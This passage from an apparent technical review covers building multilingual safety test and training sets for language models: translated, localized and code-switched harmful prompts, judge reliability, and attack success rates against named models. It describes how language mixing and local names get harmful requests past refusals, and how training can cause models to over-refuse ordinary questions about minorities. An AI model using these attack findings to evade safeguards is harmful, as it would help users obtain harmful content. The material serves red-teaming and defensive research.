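| Part of the set | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Harmful variants | about 1,538,000 |
| Harmless variants | 207,167 |
| Localized attacks | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,841,915 |

The 109,425 valid templates produced about 94% of the harmful variants they could have. The 2,000 training seeds account for 1,473,095 of the prompts, and the 500 test seeds for the other 368,820.

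All the prompts the pipeline produces come from 2,500 original requests. The fillers are fairly varied, with about 71% of the harmful ones distinct within their language, but some slots are repetitive. In the HarmBench prompts, nearly a fifth of the fillers for a database system were PostgreSQL. In languages that use capital letters, 20 first names, of which Elena was the most common, made up 16.4% of all the names in the WildGuardMix prompts.

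The extra variants reveal failures that a single version would miss. On the WildGuardMix test seeds, between 60% and 100% of each model's unsafe answers came from templates that succeeded with some fillers and failed with others. Testing one filler per template would have missed about half of the templates that could get a harmful answer. The paraphrases also succeeded more often than the main translation against all seven models compared, by up to 3.7 percentage points. Paraphrasing made no such difference on HarmBench's short, direct requests.

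### What templates lose

Every MSafeTemp prompt is a single message, so the set doesn't cover attacks that build up over a conversation. Those attacks were far more effective than single requests in Marx and Dunaiski's tests.

Each seed appears in only three wordings per language, all of which keep the scenario of the English original. The pipeline also drops seeds whose harm lies in the text as a whole rather than in a few replaceable words, so these attacks are probably underrepresented.

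A less obvious problem is that new fillers can change what a request is about and make its harm label wrong. Neuwinger and colleagues had a model label the harm in each English seed, and every descendant inherited that label. One English seed asks for a lawful system to track people who bully or abuse others online, but a Ukrainian variant asks for one that tracks political dissidents using their private encrypted messages, which is much more serious. Another seed concerns an employer who won't hire women over 35, but a Swiss German variant is about older people in general, so a label of sex discrimination would no longer fit. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem for localized attacks, but both of these examples used generic fillers.

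Wrong labels matter most when a developer uses the labels to balance the training data or to report results by type of harm. Relabelling a sample in each language would show how common wrong labels are.

### Writing the refusals

Each harmful prompt in the training set needs a refusal. The easiest approach is to translate English refusals, which any translation system will accept because they are harmless. This works if the prompt is also a direct translation. With refilled templates, an English refusal may mention details that are no longer in the prompt, so it's better to write the refusal after the prompt is finished.

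Neuwinger and colleagues had Gemma write refusals of three lengths and had GPT-OSS-120B check them. Krasnodębska and colleagues discarded any refusal that came back in the wrong language. That filter is worth copying, since training on such refusals would teach the model to switch languages whenever it declines.

Qin, Wang and colleagues argue in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) that answers in every target language are expensive to produce and prone to translation errors. Their method needs only the translated requests. One copy of the model gets a request in both English and, say, Bengali, and is told to reason in English and answer in Bengali. A second copy gets only the Bengali request and is trained to match the first copy's answers. The method can only transfer what the model already does in English, so weak English refusals would need to be improved first.

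### Keeping records

Each prompt should be stored with enough information to trace it back to its source. MSafeTemp records the seed, the template family, the language, the type of variant, the judge's results and the training or test assignment. *HaloGuard 1.0* also logs which translation model handled each prompt and what happened at each stage. If a native speaker finds a bad Amharic prompt, the developer can find every other prompt that the same model translated into Amharic.

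Both datasets have gaps in their records. MSafeTemp doesn't store the fillers separately, so Neuwinger and colleagues had to recover them by comparing each prompt with its template before measuring how varied they were. In the WildGuardMix prompts, about 14% of the recovered fillers included part of a neighbouring word. Astroware left the language tags off all 10,451 of its test prompts, so nobody can use those records to measure how well the guard model does in each language.

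## Checking translations and the judges that score them

A translated attack set can contain thousands of prompts in languages that nobody on the developer's team reads. The translations may not preserve the meaning of the English seed prompts, and the judge model that labels the answers may be less accurate in some languages than in others. Either problem can create a false gap in refusal rates between languages or hide a real one.

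### How a bad translation misleads

Translation can damage a harmful request in three ways:

- **The harm vanishes.** One English prompt in MultiJail is about drugging someone's drink. The Chinese version asks how to sneak a sip of it.
- **The harm changes.** GPT-4 sometimes took a computer script for a theatre script in 2023. In MultiJail, a question about attacking a country with nuclear weapons became, in Bengali, one about letting a country build them.
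- **The text turns to gibberish**, so that a native speaker can't tell what it asks for.

The MultiJail examples come from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated MultiJail's translations.

A request that loses its harmful meaning in translation can make a model's safety score too high or too low. If the model answers it and the judge calls the answer safe, the model gets credit for safety without having faced a harmful request. If the judge calls the answer harmful, perhaps because the topic still sounds suspicious, the model is penalized for a harmless answer. The second error affected two of the prompts in the Latvian check by Kanepajs and colleagues.

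In training, the developer pairs each translated attack with a refusal. If a bad translation turns the attack into a harmless request, the pair teaches over-refusal. If it turns the attack into gibberish, the pair probably teaches the model to decline text that looks unfamiliar, which in a low-resource language could be a lot of ordinary text. Harmless test prompts in that language would reveal this problem, but the attack success rate would not, because test prompts from the same translator would be garbled in the same way and the model would refuse them too.

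### Checks from cheapest to dearest

The cheap checks can run on every prompt, which saves the readers' time for what the programs can't settle.

1. **Reread the English seeds.** Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 MultiJail seeds, and it called 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. No translation can turn that into an attack.
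2. **Identify the language.** A small classifier finds prompts that came back in English or in the wrong language. It can't tell whether the text means the right thing.
3. **Score the translation.** A quality model compares the English and the translation and returns a number.
4. **Translate it back.** A different system turns the prompt back into English, and a person or a program compares the two English versions.
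5. **Test the intent.** A judge model answers narrow questions about whether the action, the target and the details have survived.
6. **Ask native speakers** to rate a sample.

Back-translation lets a developer who doesn't know Bengali read a Bengali prompt, but it can also hide an error. In translation, one MultiJail prompt about selling illegal drugs became a question about selling medicine. English uses "drug" for both, so the back-translation could match the original word for word.

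Zhang and colleagues asked readers to rate the translated prompts from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent), and to mark down fluent translations that had lost the harmful intent. The readers gave 40 of the 945 prompts a 1 or a 2 and found noticeable problems in another 66. Together these make up 11% of the set, even though professional native speakers had translated it and others had spot-checked it. If 4% of prompts are seriously bad, a reader has to check about 75 random prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A random sample of 20 would contain none about 44% of the time.

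### What quality scores can and can't detect

Some of the best-known translation scores don't suit a new attack set. The standard version of COMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations, needs a trusted reference translation, which a developer translating new attacks doesn't have. CometKiwi needs only the source text and the translation. LaBSE turns both texts into vectors and measures how close they are, but one mistranslated word in a long prompt moves the vector very little, even if that word made the prompt harmful.

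Zhang and colleagues compared four automatic scores with the native speakers' ratings. The table shows the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score and the reader's ratings put the prompts in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

| Score | Bengali | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.176 | 0.151 | −0.018 |
| COMET | 0.336 | 0.253 | 0.123 |
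| CometKiwi | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.096 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.358 | 0.284 | 0.178 |

The scores did no worse in Bengali than in Chinese, which the paper suggests may mean they hold up better than expected in low-resource languages. But they were weak in all three languages, partly because readers rated nearly nine in ten prompts good or excellent, leaving little difference in quality to rank. Such scores are still useful for choosing which prompts a person should read first. Using a strict cut-off is riskier, and Marx and Dunaiski's similarity filter left them with 47 prompts.

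### How much of the gap comes from translation

Zhang and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of a language in general from what goes wrong with one prompt in one language. They ran 16 models from five companies at up to four settings of randomness, 61 configurations in all, and had each answer every MultiJail prompt ten times. GPT-5.2 scored the 1.9 million answers. The researchers then fitted a model from educational testing, in which the language models are the pupils and the prompts are the exam questions:

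P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

- θ is how safe the model is overall, and δ adjusts this for the language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes prompts in general.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- τ (tau) is what remains, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language.

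In English, γ, δ and τ are all zero. A positive τ means that models answer the translated prompt less safely than expected from the English result and the language's general effect. The researchers chose the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ values close to zero so that γ and τ could be estimated separately.

In a hypothetical case where α is 1, δ and γ are 0, and θ − β is 3, the model answers the English prompt safely 95.3% of the time. A τ of 0.125 lowers this to 94.7%, and a τ of 0.582 lowers it to 91.8%.

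Those two values are the averages Zhang and colleagues found for well-translated prompts (rated 4 or 5) and badly translated ones (rated 1 or 2). Across all prompts, though, translation quality was almost unrelated to τ. The correlation was about −0.10 with the automatic scores, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation, and −0.010 with the native speakers' ratings. On XSafety, a second multilingual set, the correlation was −0.02.

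These results fit together because a handful of prompts produce nearly the whole difference. The paper lists six mistranslations with very high τ (8.20, 5.19, 2.41, 1.80, 1.67 and 1.33), which add up to 20.6. The 40 badly translated prompts average 0.582, for a total of about 23.3, so the other 34 must average about 0.08, which is less than the good translations do. This is a reason for developers to look for the worst prompts rather than try to raise the average quality score.

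Translation error doesn't fully explain even the most extreme case, a question about hot-wiring a car with a τ of 8.20 in Bengali. The Bengali version asks how to warm up a car, yet only 43% of the answers to it across all the models were rated safe, so either the models or the judge guessed what the writer meant. The same question had a τ of 7.92 in Thai, and the Thai version is not among the six, so the Thai reader must have found it at least adequate.

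### Filtering for intent: an example in Igbo

If translation errors caused a gap, removing the bad translations should shrink it. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* includes a test of this kind. Ten models received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page, and could either open the page or decline. They opened it for 46.9% of the requests in English and 74.5% in Igbo, a gap of 27.5 points. (This is a gap in willingness to fetch the page, which comes before any harmful answer.)

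GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then separately checked whether each translation kept the requested action, its target, its constraints and the details needed to act on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked the lower-resource languages. Under the strictest filter, the Igbo gap was still 23.3 points, with a 95% interval from 20.2 to 26.3.

The filter removed 4.2 points, about 15% of the gap. The requests it rejected must have had a larger gap than the ones it kept, which suggests that bad translation inflated the first figure. Bad translation can't explain the rest of the gap unless the judges missed many errors. That is possible, since all the judges were language models, and a bad translation would pass if they all misread the Igbo in the same way. GPT-4.1 was also one of the ten models under test.

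The same procedure works for an attack success rate. The tester computes the gap with English on all requests, then on only those that pass the intent check, using the same set of requests for both languages each time. Reporting both figures is better than reporting only the filtered one, because long or slangy requests are probably the most likely to fail the check and may also be the most likely to get past a refusal.

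### Which harms survive translation

In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked whether some kinds of attack lose more in translation than others. Their test set, CompositeHarm, has 280 English prompts. Half come from AttaQ, a set of adversarial prompts that the paper describes as full of role play and indirect wording, and half from MM-SafetyBench, which covers everyday harms such as fraud and hate speech. NLLB translated the prompts into Hindi, Marathi, Assamese, Gujarati and Kannada, and students fluent in each language corrected the translations. Three open models answered the prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

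The first two columns of figures below are averages over the three models. The last is what remains when both are subtracted from 100%.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

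According to the paper, the adversarial prompts became much more effective in the Indic languages, while the everyday harms rose less steeply. It gives no separate figures for the two halves, so the size of the difference is unknown. The everyday half may also be a poor test of translation, because a bad Gujarati translation can't weaken a prompt much if it had little effect in English. MM-SafetyBench was designed for models that read images as well as text, and Shukla and colleagues say that its prompts added little to either rate and mostly drew off-topic or made-up answers.

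The large "neither" column has a similar explanation. The paper's averages put this share at 56.0% in English, the same as in Gujarati and higher than in Hindi. They don't support its claims that the share is much smaller in English and that it is a sign of safety breaking down in Indic languages. Among the remaining answers, Gujarati has about half as many refusals as English and more than four times as many harmful answers.

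Zhang and colleagues used τ to study the same question. Among the 100 prompt-and-language pairs with the highest τ, theft averaged 4.02 and discrimination 2.17, and they concluded that concrete, physical harms transfer worse than abstract ones. The theft average is high largely because of the car question, which appears in the list in at least seven languages. Without those seven entries, the other 11 theft pairs average about 2.1, no higher than discrimination. Weapons prompts, which average 2.70 over 16 pairs, support the claim somewhat better.

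Neither study establishes which harms are preserved in translation. Both suggest checking slang, role play and indirect wording first, because the harm in these depends on a few words or on the tone.

### Judges that read some languages better than others

Even when the prompts are sound, the rates depend on the judge. A judge model may label an answer differently when it reads the original than when it reads an English translation. In the tool-use study, GPT-4o's labels on the original answers matched its labels on NLLB's English translations for 72.4% to 94.7% of answers in the lower-resource languages. With a second translation service added, all three labels agreed for 60.3% to 85.5% of the Igbo and Swahili answers, depending on the condition.

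Native speakers can tell which label is right, but testers rarely have them for the languages where the judge's accuracy is most in doubt. The same study had one native speaker each for English, Chinese and Hindi label 400 answers, and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 85%, 81% and 78% of them. For Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the study relied on agreement between models.

Zhang and colleagues published two measures of agreement for each MultiJail language. The table's middle column shows agreement among three judges (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 945 answers per language, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The last column shows agreement between GPT-5.2 and two human evaluators on 30 answers per language.

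| Language | Three judge models | GPT-5.2 and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.803 | 1.000 |
| Italian | 0.781 | 0.820 |
| English | 0.777 | 0.959 |
| Vietnamese | 0.733 | 0.880 |
| Thai | 0.725 | 0.802 |
| Arabic | 0.717 | 1.000 |
| Swahili | 0.717 | 1.000 |
| Chinese | 0.713 | 0.732 |
| Bengali | 0.676 | 0.726 |
| Javanese | 0.658 | 0.742 |

The judges agreed least in Javanese and Bengali, two of the three low-resource languages, but in Swahili, the third, they agreed as well as in Arabic and slightly better than in Chinese. The human column is much less certain, because with 30 answers, few of them harmful, a single disagreement can change kappa a lot. The evaluators also read the answers through Google Translate, except in Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

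Changing the judge also changes the measured attack success rates. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as judge, the rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 6.60% to 9.74%, and the rate for the least safe Grok configuration rose from 28.82% to 32.65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the Grok rate fell by about a percentage point. Such a shift does not change the refusal gap if it is the same in every language, but the gap does change if, for example, a judge is stricter in English than in Yoruba.

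Among the open models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested on HarmBench, Apertus-8B had a gap of only 1.6 points between English and the other languages, so a judge whose strictness differed by two points between them could reverse its sign. Olmo's gap of 13.7 points would survive a shift of the size that Zhang and colleagues saw. Neuwinger and colleagues rejudged 5,000 of the answers with two models from a different family and report that the direction of their main results held. This supports large gaps like Olmo's much more than small ones like Apertus-8B's. They also warn that their judge comes from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, one of the safest models in the panel, and may favour it.

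### A third label for answers that are neither

Confused answers make a model look safer, as they did for GPT-4 in Hmong, unless the judge labels them separately. In CompositeHarm, for example, a model asked in Kannada for help with phishing replied with facts about the Kannada language and the region's silk and sandalwood.

How often this happens depends on the model. The tool-use study audited the non-harmful answers of four small models told to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were real refusals, and another 51.5% either blamed the language or were unusable. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok models answered 22.0% of the MultiJail prompts harmfully in English but only 12.3% in Bengali. They suspected that the models simply understood less Bengali, so they had GPT-4.1 mini look for answers that showed incomprehension. It found them in only about 2% of the answers in Javanese, Swahili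 and Bengali. Excluding those answers raised the harmful rate in Javanese only from 15.39% to 16.14%, so Grok really was less safe in English.

### Judges inside the translation pipeline

Neuwinger and colleagues also used a judge model to accept or reject prompts while building MSafeTemp. Early versions of the judge sometimes produced a correct explanation that a prompt was harmful and then gave the opposite verdict, which caused most of the early rejections. They fixed this by asking the judge for a separate yes or no on each criterion and combining the answers with ordinary code.

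The researchers also asked a language model to check grammar. An audit of the German prompts showed that most of the problems it flagged were not real and that it sometimes introduced new errors, so they dropped the check. Given these results in German, there is little reason to trust a model's unaudited grammar checks in Yoruba.

Fluent speakers checked 600 of MSafeTemp's labels and accepted 91% of the "harmful" ones but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They also rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit, which is good evidence that templates can produce fluent text. The study had too few raters per language to tell whether the labels are worse in some languages than in others.

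The low figure for benign prompts also matters in training, because MSafeTemp pairs benign twins with helpful answers. If fluent speakers judge a third of the twins to be still harmful, some of those answers may teach the model to help with requests it should decline. A random sample of 100 prompts of each kind would contain about 35 disputed labels among the benign prompts and 9 among the harmful ones. A developer who can pay for only a few hours of a native speaker's time should therefore probably use most of them to check the benign twins.

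## Adapting attacks to local culture

A fluent, accurate translation of an attack can still be about the wrong country. For example, if an English seed prompt asks for help with a fake US Social Security card, its Thai translation still asks about an American document, which few people writing in Thai would want. Training on the translation teaches a model to refuse in Thai, but it doesn't cover the Thai documents, politicians or extremist groups that a Thai user might ask about. Localized attacks address this by replacing the American details with ones from the target culture.

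### Global and local harms

Some requests are harmful everywhere. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking how to rob a house, and contrast it with a request for another joke about Jews, which they say may not be relevant in India.

Harmful requests often involve a familiar act with a local target, such as a call to harass a particular minority or a false claim about a particular election. In other cases, whether a request is harmful at all depends on local law, custom or conditions. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Inuwa-Dutse, who found that a model used in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. An attack set translated from English is unlikely to include questions about those products, because the original prompt writers had probably never heard of them.

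According to the same review, the developers of LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier for Singapore, found that naively translated training data lowered the classifier's performance.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) notes that harmful acts such as demanding money or telling a child to keep a secret occur in every language, though the words for them differ. A model that recognized the acts themselves would therefore need few examples of local wording. The paper presents this as a hypothesis because the test sets needed to check it don't exist yet.

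Five open moderation systems were tested on whether they could tell harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than a single native speaker. Existing systems therefore seem to rely heavily on wording, at least when they moderate posts, and local examples may still be useful.

### A human-annotated set

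*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and Ermis, 2024) presents the first human-annotated red-teaming prompts in several languages that separate global from local harms. Developers can use this split to check whether a model trained on one kind of harm also refuses the other, which they can't do with a translated set. The paper also compares training methods for reducing both kinds at once, and reports good results in six languages with little loss of general performance.

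The prompts, released as Aya Red-teaming, are now a weak test for many models. Neuwinger and colleagues ran them on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, before any extra safety training, and found harm rates of 0.5% to 2.1%. The same models had attack success rates of 2.3% to 21.5% on the translated HarmBench requests in MSafeTemp. The two tests use different judges, so the gap is only approximate. Developers may also have trained on Aya Red-teaming, which is public.

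### How MSafeTemp adds local material

Human annotators are too expensive for dozens of languages, so Neuwinger and colleagues automated the work. They start from the translated templates, in which labelled slots stand in for the harmful words, and fill some of the slots with real local names:

1. **Write a cultural card.** Gemma-4-31B writes one card per language, listing groups, organizations, charged concepts, places, historical events, public figures and "institutional red lines". For each entry, the card records its social context, its grammatical form and the roles it can and can't play in a request. Gemini Flash 3.6 checks the card.
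2. **Match entries to slots.** A judge model decides which entries could fill each slot. An entry must be the right type of thing, make historical sense in the sentence and suit the seriousness of the request. It must also not turn a victim into a perpetrator or the reverse.
3. **Write the request.** Gemma writes the prompt around the chosen entry and can reword the rest to fit.
4. **Judge the result.** The finished prompt has to pass the same final check as the ordinary translated attacks.

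The matching step accepted only 28% of the WildGuardMix templates and 27% of the HarmBench ones. Many requests have no natural place for a local name, and forcing one in would produce nonsense. Between 91% and 95% of the prompts written from the accepted templates passed the final check. The localized attacks cover 43 languages for WildGuardMix and 58 for HarmBench, though HarmBench has only 9,463 localized attacks.

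One German example starts from a HarmBench request for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. With generic fillers, it became a request for a message calling on football fans to harass a referee. The localized version addressed a real far-right movement and targeted naturalized citizens, using a far-right insult for them. Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic versions and complied with the localized one. This doesn't show that the local names caused the failure, because Gemma had also reworded the request.

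Inherited harm labels are a problem here too. Localizing the Ukrainian request about tracking dissidents changed the targets to Russians, referred to by a derogatory wartime name.

Nearly all the local names come from short lists. The cards for the WildGuardMix languages have between 19 and 68 entries, with a median of 37, and supplied 98% of the local fillers. The Swahili card has 19, and its five most common entries make up 77% of the local fillers in that language. More prompts from the same card would add little variety in local names.

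### Whether localized attacks work better

Neuwinger and colleagues compared localized and translated attacks on seven models. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the languages that have both versions.

| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localized | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
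| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.1% | 5.9% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 8.7% |

On HarmBench, localized attacks were clearly less successful against five of the seven models. The difference for GPT-OSS was too small to be sure of, and Apertus-8B was more vulnerable to the localized versions. On WildGuardMix, localized attacks were less successful against six of the seven, including Apertus-8B, and localization made no real difference for Olmo.

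This comparison probably exaggerates how weak the localized attacks are. Neuwinger and colleagues say it compares the same templates, but the translated averages may cover every template, since they are almost identical to the averages for all the translated prompts. Only about a quarter of the templates have a localized version, so the two columns would then contain different mixes of requests. Templates with room for a local group or event are probably more often about harassment or misinformation than about computer code or chemicals, and models may refuse harassment and misinformation requests more readily.

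Localization also made the attacks stronger in some languages, which the averages don't show. In Hausa, it raised the HarmBench attack success rate for seven of the eight models with published results. The rate rose from 11.0% to 19.9% for Llama and from 11.1% to 38.6% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Each language has only about 170 localized prompts, many of them versions of the same request, so a single language could look unusual by chance. But a rise this consistent across models is a good reason to test Hausa separately.

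In a second experiment, Neuwinger and colleagues separated the effect of local names from the effect of rewording. They had Gemma insert the same local names, changing only the grammar around them, then tested two models in 12 languages. They compared attack success rates on the same requests in the same languages, so differences in topic can't explain the results.

| Version of the attack | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
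|---|---|---|
| Generic fillers, original wording | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local names, original wording | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Local names, reworded | 13.9% | 14.4% |

All three versions worked about equally well. This fits the finding by Oppong and colleagues that a model's internal representations of literal and localized prompts are almost the same.

Although the rates were similar, the generic and local versions often succeeded on different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index:

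overlap = requests that both versions got through / requests that at least one version got through

The overlap was 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other, where 1 would mean that the two versions succeeded on exactly the same requests. About 45% of the requests that succeeded in only one version did so with the local names.

Out of 100 requests that got through in at least one version, both versions would succeed on 40 to 45, only the version with local names would succeed on about 25, and only the version with generic fillers would succeed on about 30. A tester who used only generic fillers would therefore miss about a quarter of these requests, and one who used only local names would miss nearly a third.

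Localized attacks therefore add coverage but should not replace the translated ones. The extra coverage may not come from culture, though. Whether a prompt succeeds often depends on its fillers even when none of them are local, so two sets of generic fillers would also succeed on somewhat different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues don't report the overlap between two generic sets. If that overlap were also about 0.4, a second set of generic fillers would find as many new failures as the local names did, with less work.

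### Adapting the English before translating it

CultureGuard, from NVIDIA, adapts the prompts while they are still in English, because open models handle English best. Joshi and colleagues used it to turn an English safety dataset into training data for a guard model in Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The main steps are:

1. A language model sorts the English examples into generic ones and ones tied to a culture. GPT-4o agreed with 95% of its decisions.
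2. Mixtral-8x22B rewrites the cultural examples for the target culture. The researchers chose it partly because it doesn't refuse to adapt harmful text. In the paper's Indian example, the joke about Jews becomes one about Sardars, a common name for Sikh men.
3. Four models vote on whether the new text is safe. The example stays only if the majority gives it the same label as the original.
4. Google Translate translates the examples into the target language.
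5. The researchers translate each one back into English and discard it if its safety label has changed. They also remove the worst translations.

GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. Joshi and colleagues say that Mixtral sometimes returned the text unchanged or made only superficial changes. Lemofouet and colleagues write that native speakers validated the data, but the CultureGuard paper describes a pipeline that needs no human input, with a manual check of a small subset.

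The vote on labels prevents CultureGuard from representing cultures that disagree about what is harmful. If a remark is harmless in the US but a serious insult in Thailand, the adapted example should get a new label, and the pipeline then discards it. CultureGuard can still change who a harmful request is about. MSafeTemp has a similar limit because all its attacks come from English seeds. Neither method would produce the Hausa question about toxic products unless it started from a similar English prompt.

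CultureGuard compares a model trained with cultural adaptation to one trained on translations alone, a comparison that MSafeTemp's attack results can't provide. Averaged over eight multilingual measures, the adapted version scored 82.78 out of 100 and the translation-only version 81.69. Nearly half of that gain came from PolyGuardPrompts, a test set that combines real conversations with checked translations. If cultural knowledge had caused the improvement, the gains should have been largest on CultureGuard's own test set, which went through the same adaptation, but they were only 0.74 points for prompts and 0.10 for answers. The released model was also trained on synthetic jailbreaks and averaged about 84.2, so the jailbreaks may have helped more than the adaptation.

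Translation-only training also did well on Aya Red-teaming, scoring 93.81, but that set doesn't test for over-flagging. As with CREST, these scores are for a guard model, so they don't establish whether localized attacks improve refusal training in a chatbot.

### Regional sets

Regional projects can start from local problems instead of English prompts. Lemofouet and colleagues say that SEA-SafeguardBench uses prompts in Southeast Asian languages and focuses on the region's social and cultural risks. IndoSafety covers Indonesian languages, and UbuntuGuard is a benchmark of safety policies for African languages. Neuwinger and colleagues say that all three are more locally valid than broad translated sets, but that such work covers selected regions or tests classifiers.

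Regional sets are therefore more useful for checking a localized attack set than for replacing it. If a model refuses the localized attacks in MSafeTemp but fails on IndoSafety, the Indonesian card probably lacks something important. Developers would have to keep the regional prompts out of the training data for this check to work.

Hate-speech researchers have gone further in involving native speakers. Sabadin and colleagues describe Multilingual HateCheck, for which native-speaking experts wrote contrasting hateful and harmless examples in ten languages, and AfriHate, which native speakers annotated in 15 African languages. Both datasets contain labeled posts rather than requests to a chatbot, but the contrasting pairs in Multilingual HateCheck show how a harmless example can use the same sensitive word as a harmful one.

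### Who decides what is harmful

Native speakers often disagree with one another. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Sap and colleagues found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Most of the MSafeTemp checks had one or two reviewers per language, too few to reveal this kind of disagreement.

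The cultural cards depend on even fewer people. Neuwinger and colleagues edited the cards by hand only for a few languages they knew, and models wrote and checked the rest. Fluent speakers rated the cultural fit of MSafeTemp's prompts highly, but the published score combines the localized attacks with the others.

Each language also has a single card, although Spanish and Arabic are spoken in many countries with different politics. English has no card, so the set contains no English attacks localized for Nigeria, India or Ireland.

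The entries themselves can stereotype groups. Each one records which roles a group may play, and the judge rejects prompts that swap victims and perpetrators. This prevents absurd prompts, but when people in the country still argue about a conflict, assigning these roles means taking a side. A model that learned about the conflict mostly from English sources may favour the same side as those sources.

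Refusal training could also teach a model to associate a group's name with refusing. Sabadin and colleagues cite Dixon and colleagues, who found in 2018 that words for identities become false signs of toxicity when they appear too often in abusive training examples. MSafeTemp could have this problem because its benign twins replace the harmful filler with a harmless one instead of asking something harmless about the same group. A model might then see a minority's name dozens of times, nearly always before a refusal, and start declining ordinary questions about that minority. The over-refusal scores would not reveal this, since the benign twins in the test also omit the names.

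The remedy is to add harmless requests that use the names on the card, such as a question about a group's history or festivals. For slurs, the harmless examples should include people using the word about themselves. In 2021, Röttger and colleagues tested four moderation systems, which classified only about 18% to 40% of such uses as harmless.

Training on one government's view of harm is a separate danger. The "institutional red lines" on a card could include both a law against inciting violence and one against criticizing a ruler. Lemofouet and colleagues describe ML-Bench, a test set in 14 languages that draws its policies from regional regulations. Laws are easier to document than customs, but following them without review could produce a model that discusses a government's abuses in English and refuses to in the language of the people living under it.

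Developers can reduce this risk by recording where each entry on a card came from and having native speakers with different political and ethnic backgrounds review it. If the reviewers agree that a request would hurt someone, it can go into refusal training. If they disagree mainly about whether an opinion is acceptable, leaving the request out is usually safer, because training the model to refuse it would favour one side.

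## Adding prompts that mix languages

Each prompt in a translated attack set is normally in a single language, but many bilingual people mix languages when they write. Someone in Nairobi may start a message in Swahili and finish it in English. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in Swahili and in English may not refuse a request that mixes the two.

### How bilingual people mix languages

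Code-switching means using two or more languages within one message. In *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) describe it as the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging platforms. Lemofouet and colleagues write that in many African settings it is an ordinary way to talk, not an attempt to trick anyone.

| Form | Example | Meaning |
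|---|---|---|
| Switching between sentences | Ya terminé el informe. Can you check it before lunch? | I've finished the report. Can you check it before lunch? |
| Switching within a sentence | Por favor, manda el report a mi teacher mañana. | Please send the report to my teacher tomorrow. |
| Writing a language in another script | Mujhe kal jaldi jaana hai. (Hindi, usually मुझे कल जल्दी जाना है) | I have to go early tomorrow. |

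When people switch languages within a sentence, one usually supplies the grammar and the other some of the words. Linguists call these the matrix language and the embedded language. In the second example, Spanish is the matrix language and English is embedded.

Speakers tend to switch languages where the word order of both languages agrees. English has "the red car" and Spanish has "el carro rojo", so a switch between the noun and the adjective sounds wrong in either order. Speakers also rarely attach an ending from one language to a root from the other, as in "eatiendo".

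Transliteration means writing a language in another script. It mixes scripts, not languages, but it often occurs alongside language mixing, as in Hindi–English messages typed in Latin letters. Transliteration has no fixed spelling, so people write the Hindi word नहीं ("not") as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nahee*, and a model may have seen some of these far more often than others.

### Mixing many languages at once

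The best-known experiments used mixtures that no one would produce in conversation. For *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) had GPT-4o combine the ten language versions of each MultiJail prompt into one. The combined prompts contain 7.8 languages on average. The researchers sent them to ten models and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. The table gives attack success rates for the six models with full published results.

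| Model | English | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43% | 19.01% | 29.52% |
| GPT-4o | 13.65% | 21.02% | 26.03% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27% | 8.89% | 3.18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.28% | 28.59% | 33.63% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.45% | 41.11% | 46.74% |
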